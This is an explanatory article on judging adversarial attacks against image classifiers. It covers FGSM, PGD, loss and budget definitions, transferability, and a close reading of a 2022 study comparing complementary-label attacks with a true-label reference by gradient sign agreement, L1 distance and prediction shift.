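# Judging the quality of adversarial examples: agreement with a reference gradient, distance, and change in prediction

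## Adversarial examples, attacks and what counts as strength

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that somebody has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a picture by shifting its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The problem is older than deep learning, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known cases to 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to use gradients to make such inputs for neural networks.

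An attack is a procedure for making adversarial examples. Many attacks exist, and *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) alone tested 102 implementations of 20 of them. Defenders use attacks too, both to test models and to train them. Attackers and defenders both need to judge the quality of an attack's output, and a common method is to compare it with the output of an attack that has access to more information.

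### Scores, probabilities and loss

A classifier takes an input $x$, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and computes one score $Z_i(x)$ for each class. These raw scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

People read $p_i(x)$ as the probability the model gives to class $i$, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. For example, if a model gives an image the scores 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

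If the true label $y$ is "cat", the cross-entropy loss is $L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, here about 0.41. The loss is zero when the model gives the true label probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, here $2 - 1 = 1$. A negative margin means the model has misclassified the input.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and asks how the loss changes with the input. The answer is the gradient $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, which has one entry per input coordinate: how fast the loss rises as that coordinate increases. Backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses, computes it cheaply. For cross-entropy it works out as

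$$\nabla_x L(x, y) = \sum_j p_j(x)\, \nabla_x Z_j(x) - \nabla_x Z_y(x)$$

A small step along this gradient lowers the true class's score relative to those of the other classes, and the most likely of these classes influence the gradient most. Because $y$ appears on the right-hand side, someone who knows every weight in the model but not the true label cannot compute this gradient.

### The budget

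Given enough freedom an attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a dog, which would prove nothing. So attacks work under a limit on the perturbation $\delta$, the change added to the clean input $x$. Three norms commonly measure its size:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the size of the largest single change. L1 and L∞ can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, has 3,072 coordinates, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving every coordinate by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of 0.03, an L2 size of 1.74 and an L1 size of 96. Moving one coordinate from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in all three. The second perturbation is more than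 thirty times larger by L∞ and about a hundred times smaller by L1.

The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. Under L∞, each coordinate can change independently by up to $\varepsilon$, so the allowed region is a box around the clean input. The altered image must also stay within the valid range of pixel values. Units vary between papers. A budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 means 8 out of 255, while a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, refers to a scale from 0 to 1.

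### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues follows from pretending that the loss is linear near the clean input. Write $g$ for the gradient there. Then

$$L(x + \delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The first term is fixed, so the attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible. Under an L∞ budget each $\delta_i$ can be anything from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, independently of the rest, and so each term can be maximised by itself: take $\delta_i = \varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$ where it is negative. That gives

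$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

and a predicted rise in loss of $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$. Only the signs of the gradient matter to the step. (Under an L2 budget the sizes would matter too, and the best linear step would be $\varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$.)

The formula also explains why such small changes have such a large effect. Each coordinate contributes a little, and all the contributions have the same sign, so the total grows in proportion to the number of coordinates if the typical size of a gradient entry stays the same. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

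For logistic regression, a model with a single linear score, no perturbation within the same per-pixel budget raises the loss more than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.25. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions. FGSM still fools ordinary networks much of the time, but an attack that does not rely on a single gradient could do much better.

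Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard choice. Its update is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y))\right)$$

The search starts at the clean input or at a random point in the box. Each round moves every coordinate by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss at the current point. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the nearest allowed point, which under L∞ means clipping each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its clean value and to the valid pixel range. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, so without the projection a coordinate that kept moving one way would end up 14 from its starting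 value.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the box, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist, but the clustering is a decent reason to use PGD as a yardstick.

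The same paper put attack and defence into one formula. Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, becomes a min-max problem over the model's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \;\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss for one input and a fixed model. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. FGSM and PGD both solve the inner problem approximately, and PGD usually gets closer to the maximum.

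### Strength and its rivals

The min-max problem leads to a natural definition of an attack's strength as the loss it reaches within the budget. Because cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, a stronger attack on an input leaves the true label with a lower probability. The definition holds the model, norm and budget fixed, so comparing two attacks under different models, norms or budgets is not very informative.

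The most common other reason people call an attack good is that the model misclassifies the result. They usually measure this by the success rate, the share of inputs for which the attack causes a misclassification within the budget. Misclassified examples usually have higher loss, but not always. If an attack leaves the cat image at 0.40 for cat and 0.30 for each of the other classes, the loss is 0.92 and the model still classifies it correctly. The loss is lower, at 0.80, if the attack leaves 0.45 for cat and 0.54 for dog, but the model is then wrong.

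Another family of attacks looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the best-known attacks of this type. They are targeted, meaning that they aim at a chosen wrong class, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any error. They minimise the perturbation's size plus a penalty for not yet having reached the chosen class. The form of the penalty mattered a good deal. On MNIST, a cross-entropy penalty and a margin-like penalty based on the gap between logits both always succeeded, but the average L2 size was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit gap.

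Success at one budget and smallest perturbation are hard to compare directly, so Cinà and colleagues plot the model's accuracy against the budget for each attack. They compare the area under that curve with the area for a composite attack, which takes the smallest successful perturbation that any tested attack found for each input. An attack that matches the composite at every budget scores 100%. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the best attack, a refinement of PGD, scored 97.6%. FGSM scored 62.9%, near the bottom, although it fooled the models on 97.6% of inputs when the budget had no limit. Scores also depend on the implementation. Under L1, the same refined PGD fell from 90.9% to about 26% in another software library, whose default of five random restarts used up the allowed model queries.

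An attack can also be good because of its transferability, meaning that its examples fool models other than the one it was run on. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, notes that people generally consider highly transferable attacks more powerful. Transferability differs from strength as defined above, and the two sometimes conflict. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made examples on one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, with an L∞ budget of 16 out of 255, and then tested them on another, Inception v4.

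| Attack | Error rate on Inception v3 (attacked directly) | Error rate on Inception v4 (transferred) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 45% |
| Basic iterative method (PGD from the clean input) | 78% | 42% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 100% | 27% |

The attacks' order of strength reverses completely when they are tested on the other model. The third attack, which steps towards the class the model assigns the lowest probability, is the strongest on the model it was run on but nearly useless on the other (an ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images without any attack). Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to one network's parameters, but did not test the idea.

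This reversal doesn't always happen. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, seven-step PGD was stronger than FGSM when run directly on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, leaving 50.0% accuracy against FGSM's 56.1%. PGD was also stronger when the examples came from an independently trained copy of the network, leaving 64.2% against 67.0%. FGSM was slightly stronger only when the examples came from a copy trained on clean images, and its 85.6% against PGD's 86.0% is practically a tie.

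Finally, an attacker may want people not to notice the change. The budget only loosely ensures this, and Carlini and Wagner warned that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that which attacks look better depends on whether they are compared at the same budget or the same success rate. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, plain PGD produced clean-looking images that transferred poorly, while two attacks designed to transfer left visible artefacts. When Dai and colleagues varied the budget to compare attacks at equal success rates, the stronger transfer attacks scored better on almost all measures of image quality.

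### Why compare an attack with a reference

Ideally, a test of strength would compare the loss an attack reaches with the highest loss possible in the box. Nobody knows that maximum for a deep network, so researchers instead compare the attack with a reference attack, which some papers call an oracle. The reference is usually PGD with the true label and full access to the model. The attack being tested typically lacks something the reference has.

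An attacker may lack the model's gradients. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none beyond the ability to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Some black-box attackers see the model's confidence scores and can estimate gradients from them, while others see only the final label. Attackers can also train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the examples transfer to the original.

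An attack may be weak because it has too little time to run. FGSM needs only one gradient. On MNIST, the strongest PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues ran took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, or 2,000 gradients per image. It reduced their robust network's accuracy to 89.3%, compared with 95.6% under FGSM. That much computation is practical in a final test but far too slow for a training loop, which has to attack every batch afresh.

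An attacker with white-box access may still lack the true label, and can use the model's own prediction instead. This produces the same attack whenever the prediction is correct, but a wrong prediction makes the attack push the input away from a wrong class, which may even correct the error. Some researchers withhold the true label on purpose. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM examples classified new FGSM examples correctly 88.7% of the time at a budget of 8, against 76.6% for clean images. They explained that a one-step perturbation computed from the true label leaves a pattern that the network can learn to recognize, so they recommended using the predicted label. In other cases the true label is unavailable. *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) deals with data in which each label names only a class that the input does not belong to.

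## A 2022 study that used the three tests together

In *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels*, Jianan Zhou, Jianing Zhu and colleagues measured how much worse an attack becomes without the true label by comparing it with PGD run with the true label. They used three tests: how well the two attacks' gradients agree in direction, how far apart the finished examples are, and how much each attack lowers the predicted probability of the true label. Much of what they found follows from the algebra of the losses.

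### Labels that name a wrong class

A complementary label $\bar{y}$ names one class to which an input does not belong, such as "not a fox" for a picture of a cat. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) proposed training classifiers on such labels because they take less work to collect, since nobody has to pick the right class from a long list. In a simple method described in a later paper by the same group, *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2019), the system picks a class at random and asks a worker whether the image belongs to it. If the worker says no, that class becomes the complementary label. The paper also suggests using complementary labels in surveys with very private questions, where the system could convert each true answer to a complementary one before saving it.

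Complementary labels carry much less information than ordinary ones. With $K$ classes, one complementary label leaves $K - 1$ candidates. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, allowed several complementary labels per input and pointed out that $K - 1$ of them identify the true label, since only one class is left.

Most methods assume that each of the $K - 1$ wrong classes is equally likely to be the complementary label. Asking the worker a random question produces this distribution if the worker answers correctly. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, call the assumption "too strong" for real annotation, which can be imbalanced and biased. Zhou and colleagues made this assumption and used one complementary label per image.

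### The backward-corrected loss

Write $L(x, j) = -\log p_j(x)$ for the cross-entropy loss that the input $x$ would have if its label were $j$. The 2019 paper by Ishida and colleagues turns this into a loss that needs only the complementary label:

$$\bar{L}(x, \bar{y}) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} L(x, j) - (K-1)\, L(x, \bar{y})$$

This is the backward-corrected loss. Its main attraction is what happens when one averages it over all $K - 1$ possible complementary labels:

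$$\frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{\bar{y} \ne y} \bar{L}(x, \bar{y}) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} L(x, j) - \sum_{\bar{y} \ne y} L(x, \bar{y}) = L(x, y)$$

The losses of the wrong classes cancel, and the ordinary loss for the true label remains.

The backward-corrected loss from a single complementary label can be quite different from the loss for the true label. Take the earlier image with scores 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, whose true label is cat. The three losses $L(x, j)$ are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. The backward-corrected loss is 1.41 for "not dog" and −0.59 for "not fox". Their average is 0.41, which correctly matches the loss for cat, but neither value is close to it, and one is negative, which cross-entropy never is. Ishida and colleagues found that this causes problems in ordinary training too. When they trained a linear model on MNIST, the average loss fell below zero after about 100 passes through the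 data, and test accuracy declined from then on.

An attack depends on the gradient rather than on the value of the loss. Like the ordinary gradient, that of the backward-corrected loss is a weighted sum of the score gradients $\nabla_x Z_j$. The weights for the cat image are:

| Loss | Cat (true) | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the true label | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Backward-corrected, "not dog" | −0.33 | 1.24 | −0.91 |
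| Backward-corrected, "not fox" | −0.33 | −0.76 | 1.09 |
| Average of the two backward-corrected rows | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The weight on the true class is the same in every row, so the single-label loss pushes the cat score down exactly as hard as the ordinary loss does. But it also pushes hard on the other classes, in ways unrelated to the true label. With "not fox", the attack pushes the dog score down more than twice as hard as the cat score, although dog is the class the model is most likely to confuse with cat.

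Proposition 2 of *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* applies this to the min-max problem of adversarial training. If the inner maximisation uses the backward-corrected loss averaged over the possible complementary labels, it is the same search as with the true label. If it uses only the one complementary label that each image actually has, the solution generally differs. The loss has to be averaged before the search, because running a separate search for each complementary label and averaging the resulting images would not generally maximise the average loss.

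Computing the average takes all $K - 1$ complementary labels, which together reveal the true label, so the equivalence doesn't offer a way to attack without knowing the true label. It does show what a single-label attack lacks. Zhou and colleagues supported this by giving each image more complementary labels, which brought training closer to training with true labels.

### Losses that look only at the complementary class

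A second family of losses drops the correction and simply penalises probability on the complementary class. *NLNL* (2019), a paper on training with unreliable labels, uses

$$-\log(1 - p_{\bar{y}}(x))$$

which is near zero when the model gives the complementary class little probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches one.

Zhou and colleagues tested seven complementary losses. Two are the backward-corrected loss and a variant that stops each class's contribution from going negative. The other five have different names and formulas:

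| Name in the study | Formula with one complementary label and equally likely wrong classes |
|---|---|
| SCL_NL | $-\log(1 - p_{\bar{y}})$ |
| FORWARD | $-\log(1 - p_{\bar{y}}) + \log(K-1)$ |
| LOG | $-(K-1)\log(1 - p_{\bar{y}})$ |
| SCL_EXP | $\exp(p_{\bar{y}})$ |
| EXP | $(K-1)\exp(p_{\bar{y}} - 1)$ |

All five depend only on $p_{\bar{y}}$ and increase with it, so their input gradients are positive multiples of one another at every point. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so all five give the same attack on the same model from the same starting point, apart from rounding errors. They therefore count as one attack when used as evidence about the quality of adversarial examples. They can still behave differently as training losses, where the length of the gradient matters.

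Maximising any of these losses raises the probability of the complementary class, so it is in effect a targeted attack on a randomly chosen wrong class. Zhou and colleagues observe that this reduces the total probability of all the other classes but doesn't guarantee that the probability of the true label falls, and they compare it to a random attacker without prior knowledge. That comparison is a bit harsh, because the true label can't have more than $1 - p_{\bar{y}}$. An attack that brings the complementary class to 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for the true one. However, a randomly chosen class may be hard to reach within the budget, and before reaching it the attack can take probability from other wrong classes instead of the true one.

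How much such an attack resembles the reference depends on the model's state, and one can calculate this for a simple case. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Negative and Positive Learning for Noisy Labels*, give the derivative of $-\log(1 - p_{\bar{y}})$ with respect to each class score:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial Z_i}\left[-\log(1 - p_{\bar{y}})\right] = \begin{cases} p_{\bar{y}} & \text{if } i = \bar{y} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{p_{\bar{y}}}{1 - p_{\bar{y}}}\, p_i & \text{if } i \ne \bar{y} \end{cases}$$

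For the ordinary loss the derivatives are $p_y - 1$ for the true class and $p_i$ for each other class. Suppose there are ten classes and the score gradients $\nabla_x Z_i$ are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to each other. Then the cosine of the angle between two input gradients equals the cosine between their lists of ten weights. (The cosine is the dot product divided by the two lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

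A completely undecided model would assign a probability of 0.1 to every class. A model that is confident and right might assign 0.90 to the true class, 0.01 to the complementary class, and an equal share of the remaining 0.09 to each of the other eight.

| Class | Undecided: ordinary loss | Undecided: complementary loss | Confident: ordinary loss | Confident: complementary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
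| True | −0.9 | −0.011 | −0.1 | −0.0091 |
| Complementary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.1 | −0.011 | 0.01125 | −0.00011 |

In the undecided case, the dot product is 0.0111 and the lengths are 0.949 and 0.105, so the cosine is 1/9, or about 0.11. In the confident case, the dot product is 0.00100 and the lengths are 0.105 and 0.0135, so the cosine is about 0.70.

The attack's loss is the same in both cases, but the probability it shifts to the complementary class comes from different places. An undecided model spreads its probability evenly, so raising the complementary class takes a little from each of the nine others, only one of which is the true class. A confident model puts nearly all its probability on the true class, so raising any other class means lowering the true one. If the model is wrongly confident in some third class, the complementary attack mainly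 pulls the input away from that class. With 0.90 on the third class, 0.01 on each of the true and complementary classes, and the rest shared equally, the cosine drops to −0.44.

Real networks don't have orthonormal score gradients, so these numbers aren't predictions for any particular model. But they show that resemblance can rise during training simply because the model is getting more confident. Comparing two attacks on the same model at the same point in training avoids this problem.

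When the model is undecided, the gradient of the backward-corrected loss with a single label has the same direction as that of $-\log(1 - p_{\bar{y}})$, so the cosine is again 1/9. When the model is confident, however, the cosine falls to about 0.001. The ordinary gradient shrinks as the model becomes sure of the right answer, while the extra gradient terms on the wrong classes stay as large as before and dominate the total.

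### An earlier comparison of gradients

In *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020) had already compared complementary gradients with ordinary ones to learn why the backward-corrected loss, which is right on average, trains deep networks so badly. They took the gradients with respect to the model's parameters and weren't studying attacks.

In one experiment they updated the model only with ordinary labels and computed the complementary gradients at each stage just for comparison, so that errors in those gradients could not accumulate in the model. They measured the cosine with the ordinary gradient in two ways, first averaging the complementary gradient over all possible labels and then using a single fixed label per image. When averaged, the backward-corrected gradient had the same direction as the ordinary gradient. With one fixed label, its direction was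 very different, and the gradient of the exponential loss $\exp(p_{\bar{y}})$, although biased, was closer to the ordinary one. The ordering is the same in the confident case above.

They also split the error into two parts. Let $f$ be the ordinary gradient for an image, $c$ the complementary gradient for the label it happened to get, and $h$ the average of $c$ over all possible complementary labels. Then

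$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|f - c\|^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\|f - h\|^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - c\|^2\right]$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error that would remain even with every label available. The second is the variance, the error from drawing one label instead of another. For the backward-corrected loss, $h$ equals $f$, so the bias is zero and all of the error is variance.

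On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, a large convolutional network, Chou and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 0.050 for the backward-corrected loss and 0.00020, about 250 times smaller, for $-\log(1 - p_{\bar{y}})$. Nearly all of the smaller error was bias. The published averages don't quite satisfy the bias-variance identity (the variance listed for the backward-corrected loss, 0.101, is twice its total error), so only the orders of magnitude are safe to use.

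Mean squared error favours short gradients, which is another reason to be careful with the size of this gap. In the confident ten-class case, the weights for $-\log(1 - p_{\bar{y}})$ have a squared error of 0.0093 against the ordinary weights. A gradient of exactly zero would have an error of 0.0111, which is almost as low, while the backward-corrected loss has an error of 72. So a low error can be partly due to a tiny complementary gradient. The cosine and sign-based attacks don't have this problem, because they ignore the gradient's length.

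Chou and colleagues assumed that a good complementary gradient points the same way as the ordinary gradient. This is reasonable for training, since the ordinary gradient is by definition the one the learner would use if it were available. In an attack, however, the reference gradient is only a means of raising the loss, and a different direction might work just as well.

### How Zhou and colleagues measured the examples

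Zhou and colleagues used a similar design for attacks. They trained one model on adversarial examples from the reference attack, PGD on the cross-entropy loss with true labels. During training, they also made examples against the same model with each of the other losses, but never trained on them. With a separate model for each loss, a difference in the examples could have come from the attacks or from the models, and some of those models barely learned anything.

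The experiments used a small convolutional network on MNIST and on Kuzushiji, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format. The perturbation budget was 0.3 under L∞. PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01, ten more than a pixel needs to reach that limit if it always moves in the same direction. The curves for each data set show averages over all the training images.

For the gradient test, they took the sign of every entry in the two input gradients and computed the cosine between the two sign vectors. PGD steps along these signs, so the test compares the directions in which the attacks move. The 0.11 and 0.70 above are cosines between raw gradients, so the curves aren't on the same scale as those values.

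Zhou and colleagues measured the L1 distance from each attack's finished example to the reference attack's example for the same image, rather than to the clean input. A small distance therefore means that the two examples are close, but it doesn't show how much the attack changed the image. An attack that left the image unchanged would get a distance equal to the size of the reference's own perturbation.

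The last test is the prediction shift:

$$p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\text{adv}})$$

The change in prediction is the predicted probability of the true label on the clean input minus its probability on the adversarial example. Computing it requires the true label, which was available to the experimenters but not to the attack. They also plotted the two probabilities separately.

Besides the seven existing losses, they tested a method of their own. Part of it is a warm-up that starts training with a very small budget and increases it gradually. The other part, the pseudo-label attack, lets the model guess the true label. It keeps a running average of the model's predictions for each image, rules out the complementary class, and takes the most probable remaining class $\hat{y}$ as the guess. The attack then maximises

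$$-(K-1)\log\left(\gamma \sum_{j \ne \bar{y}} p_j(x) + (1-\gamma)\, p_{\hat{y}}(x)\right)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is the LOG loss, and with $\gamma = 0$ it is cross-entropy on the guessed label, multiplied by a constant. During training $\gamma$ falls gradually from 1 to 0, but the study fixed it at 0.5 for the quality measurements.

In the ten-class example with $\gamma = 0.5$, a correct guess raises the cosine with the ordinary gradient from 0.11 to 0.75 for the undecided model, and from 0.70 to more than 0.99 for the confident one. A wrong guess lowers the cosine to zero for the undecided model.

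### What they concluded

Zhou and colleagues published the results as curves, without a table of values. They concluded that the existing complementary losses fail to produce high-quality adversarial examples, and reported the same pattern on both data sets and on four randomly chosen Kuzushiji images. On those individual images, the non-negative variant of the backward-corrected loss fluctuated wildly. They attributed this to the variant's rule against negative contributions, its only difference from the original loss.

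The researchers wrote that a higher cosine and a lower L1 distance indicate a closer resemblance to the reference, but "not necessarily a stronger attack". So they added the prediction shift and treated a larger shift as direct evidence of strength. This fits the definition of strength by loss, at least for a single image, because all the attacks start from the same clean input on the same model.

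The conclusion about the existing losses is quite believable, because Proposition 2 and the ten-class example both give reasons to expect it, and the design removes the most obvious confounder. But the evidence is narrower than it looks, because five of the seven losses define the same attack, and both data sets consist of small greyscale images of characters, with the same format and budget.

The comparison with their own method is less fair, because the design favours that method. The model under attack was trained on true labels, so its predictions were probably much more accurate than those of a model trained only on complementary labels. Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of the latter kind of predictions in a separate run on Kuzushiji without true labels. When the budget grew slowly, accuracy rose from 12.5% after the first pass through the data to 90.4% by the tenth. When they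 raised the budget to its full size within those ten passes, accuracy never rose above about 13%.

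## Cosine similarity and sign agreement with the reference gradient

Let $g$ be the reference gradient and let $a$ be the gradient of the loss that another attack uses, both at the same input. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a, g) = \frac{\sum_i a_i g_i}{\|a\|_2\, \|g\|_2}$$

Some researchers compute cosine similarity from the full gradients, while Zhou and colleagues used only the gradients' signs. For the same attack, the two versions can differ widely and even have opposite signs.

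### Sign agreement and chance

Suppose every entry of two sign vectors is +1 or −1. In the dot product, each coordinate contributes +1 where the signs agree and −1 where they differ, and both vectors have length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. If $A$ is the sign agreement, meaning the share of coordinates with the same sign, then

$$\cos = \frac{dA - d(1-A)}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{d}} = 2A - 1$$

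A cosine of 0.8 therefore means 90% agreement, and a cosine of 0.2 means 60%. (A gradient entry of exactly zero has no sign, so the formula needs a convention for zeros, such as counting them as +1.)

An attack that picked every sign at random would agree with the reference on about half the coordinates. Its cosine would average zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. This standard deviation is 0.036 for an MNIST image, 0.018 for CIFAR-10, and 0.0019 for an ImageNet image with 268,203 coordinates. A cosine of 0.01 on ImageNet is about five standard deviations above chance, even though it means only 50.5% agreement.

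The $1/\sqrt{d}$ yardstick assumes that the signs within one attack are independent of one another, which is wrong for most real gradients. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) averaged a gradient over square tiles and found that the result still had a fairly high cosine with the original. If two unrelated gradients each kept a single sign across every 6-by-6 tile, there would be 1/36 as many independent signs, and the spread of the cosine around zero would be six times wider. A small positive cosine between two smooth gradients is therefore weaker evidence of resemblance than $1/\sqrt{d}$ suggests.

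Some papers report a different cosine, between the clean image and its altered version, which measures how much the image changed and has little to do with gradients. Xiao and Pun (2019), in *Adaptive Gradient for Adversarial Perturbations Generation*, found that it falls as the attack takes more steps and the perturbation builds up. It is close to 1 for any small perturbation, including useless ones. If a CIFAR-10 image has a typical pixel value of 0.5 and random noise moves every coordinate by 8/255, the cosine is about 0.998.

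### What a step along the signs gains

Sign agreement gives every coordinate equal weight, but the loss does not depend on them equally. Take one step $\delta = \varepsilon s$, where $s$ is the attack's sign vector. If the loss is linear near the clean input, it rises by

$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i = \varepsilon\left(\sum_{\text{signs agree}} |g_i| \;-\; \sum_{\text{signs differ}} |g_i|\right)$$

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There Are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, use the same decomposition. It leads to a weighted form of agreement. Let $W$ be the share of the gradient's total magnitude, $\|g\|_1$, that lies in coordinates where the signs agree. Then the first-order gain is

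$$\varepsilon\, \|g\|_1\, (2W - 1)$$

This has the same form as $2A - 1$ but uses magnitudes instead of counts. FGSM with the true label has $W = 1$ and reaches the full $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.

A model with ten inputs can show how far $A$ and $W$ can differ. Suppose the reference gradient has magnitude 10 at one input and 1 at each of the other nine, so the largest possible gain is $19\varepsilon$. Attack A gets every sign right except the one at the largest entry. Attack B gets the signs right at the largest entry and four others, and attack C at the largest entry and five others.

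| Attack | Sign agreement | Cosine between signs | First-order gain, in units of ε | Cosine between perturbation and full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100% | 1 | 19 | 0.58 |
| A | 90% | 0.8 | −1 | −0.03 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 9 | 0.27 |
| C | 60% | 0.2 | 11 | 0.33 |

Attack A resembles the reference most but lowers the loss. Reversing all ten of its signs would change the cosine from 0.8 to −0.8 and the gain from −1 to 1. Attack B matches the reference signs no more often than chance, yet it achieves almost half the possible gain.

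The last column ranks the attacks correctly because the cosine between a sign step and the full reference gradient equals the first-order gain divided by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2$, which is the same for every attack that moves each coordinate by the full budget. The maximum is below 1 because a sign step moves every coordinate by the same amount, while the gradient's components differ in size. It therefore helps to compare each value with 0.58, the cosine for the reference gradient's own sign step.

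If attack A's gradient had the same magnitudes as the reference gradient and differed only in that one sign, the cosine between the two full gradients would weight each coordinate by its squared magnitude and equal −0.83. For the reversed attack it would be +0.83, even though that attack's gain is only 1 out of 19. This cosine is the right measure for a step under an L2 budget, where the attack moves by $\varepsilon a / \|a\|_2$ and gains $\varepsilon \|g\|_2 \cos(a, g)$ to first order. For an L∞ attack, it can exaggerate the value of getting a few large entries right.

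PGD's finished perturbations are harder to compare because they don't always reach the limit at every coordinate. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black and can't get any darker. If the gradient at such a pixel is negative, an attack with the right sign produces the same result as one that leaves the pixel alone, but sign agreement still counts that pixel. When perturbations differ in length, the plain sum $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ is a better guide than the cosine, which doesn't depend on length.

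Even that sum can mislead if the loss is curved. A second-order approximation adds a term to the gain:

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose $s^\top H s$ is 60 for attack B and zero for attack C. At a budget of 0.1, C gains 1.1, while B gains 0.9 from the slope and 0.3 from the curvature, for a total of 1.2. At a budget of 0.05, B gains 0.525 and C gains 0.55. The better attack thus depends on the budget, although none of the cosines have changed. The linear estimate may be least reliable for the reference itself, given that deep networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

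### How few correct signs are enough

To test how accurate the signs need to be, Ilyas and colleagues ran FGSM with the true sign at a chosen percentage of coordinates and random signs at the rest. They took a single step of 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They kept the true signs either at random coordinates (random-k) or at those with the largest gradient magnitudes (top-k).

When 20% of the signs are set correctly and the rest are random, about half of the rest are also correct, so total agreement is about 60% and the cosine between the signs is about 0.2. With this level of agreement in the random-k condition, the model misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. It probably already misclassified some of them without the attack. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment on an ImageNet model, it misclassified 208 of their 1,000 images before any attack. But even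 if a fifth of the images were already misclassified, the attack must have caused the model to misclassify about half of the rest.

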